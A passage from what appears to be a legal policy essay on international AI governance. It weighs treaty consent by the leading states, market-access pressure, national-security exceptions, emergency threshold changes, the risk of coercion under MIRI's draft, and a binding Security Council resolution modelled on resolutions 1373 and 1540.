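The leading AI states may not consent. The United States has told the Security Council that it rejects global governance of AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Trade measures work against a non-party that buys advanced chips, but American companies design most of those chips, so an embargo against the United States would mainly hurt the treaty's own members.

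Access to markets is a better source of pressure. Villalobos and Maas suggest that parties could admit products only from developers that meet the treaty's standards, wherever they are based. If the European Union, India and Japan did this together, American companies might comply even if their government never joined. Some duties would also burden a leading state much less than others. Having to warn other governments about escaped agents is a much lighter burden than a cap on training, and a leading state may well want such warnings itself.

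Exceptions for national security could remove most of what remains. Villalobos and Maas list the exceptions in the Council of Europe's AI convention among its significant gaps. If the sample article had such an exception, State A could say that it intended the agent for its armed forces, and that would probably end the case. Miotti's treaty has no such exception, which gives the major powers one more reason not to join.

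A workable compromise would let states protect secrets without exempting their conduct from the treaty. State A could omit the agent's purpose and how it worked from its notice, but it would still have to tell State B that the agent was in the waterworks. The treaty could also let a tribunal decide whether a state invoked the exception in good faith. Governments would probably still keep deliberate cyber operations out of the treaty. That would be a serious gap, but commercial developers would still have the same duties.

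Negotiation may also be slower than the technology. Sixteen years passed between the climate convention and the first binding emission limits, and several generations of AI models could be replaced in that time. But speed depends a lot on the subject. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it entered into force in October. The convention covered a narrow duty that nearly everyone wanted after a frightening accident, and it left notification of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

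A treaty's computing limits would soon be obsolete without a quick way to change them. Under MIRI's draft, the agency's head could alter a computing threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Only numbers and technical definitions could be changed this quickly, since amendments to the articles themselves would need the agreement of every party. States may still hesitate to give one official that power.

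The worry that a label will replace real duties is well founded for the General Assembly declaration, because governments could vote for it, describe the vote as action, and do nothing more. A declaration can still lead to negotiations, as the 1988 climate declaration led to a negotiating committee two years later. An AI declaration would be more useful if it set a date for starting talks and named the first duties to negotiate. In a treaty, states could avoid the problem by using the phrase "common concern" only in an article that also contains duties, though the weakest text is usually the easiest to agree on.

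Strong states might also use the designation to justify coercion. MIRI's draft carries this risk because the attacking state decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. A small country with a suspicious data centre would be at far greater risk of attack than the United States or China. The draft requires proportionate measures and forbids annexation, but those limits matter little if the evidence is wrong.

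A treaty can guard against this by letting any party bring a claim but allowing trade restrictions only after a finding by an independent body. It would also rule out the use of force. Non-parties that met the same standards would keep their access to chips, much as the Montreal Protocol allowed trade with compliant non-parties. A powerful state could still act outside the treaty, but it could not use the treaty as its justification.

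### A binding Security Council resolution

States could also avoid the delay of ratification by going to the UN Security Council. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it adopt decisions that bind every UN member, including those that object. "Threat to the peace" is also a designation, but unlike "common concern of humankind" it has a defined legal effect.

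The Council has used this power to impose general duties. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, resolution 1373 required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 of 2004 imposed similar duties to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to make developers secure their most dangerous models and report break-ins. States could not withdraw from it, and its duties would prevail over conflicting trade agreements.

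A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. That makes it suitable for dangers all five want to prevent, such as a terrorist group using a model to build a pathogen. It is a poor way to restrain the leading developers, because the United States and China could each veto the resolution or any later measure against itself. In 2004, India and Pakistan complained that a body of fifteen was legislating for everyone else, and that objection would be at least as strong for a technology that most countries hope to use.

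Enforcement would probably be weak too. The committee that oversees resolution 1540 collects governments' reports and helps them write laws, but it has no power to inspect or punish. A resolution could give a new body stronger powers if the five permanent members agreed. The resolution would not by itself allow State C to sue State A at the International Court of Justice, since a state's duty to obey the Security Council is not consent to the Court's jurisdiction.
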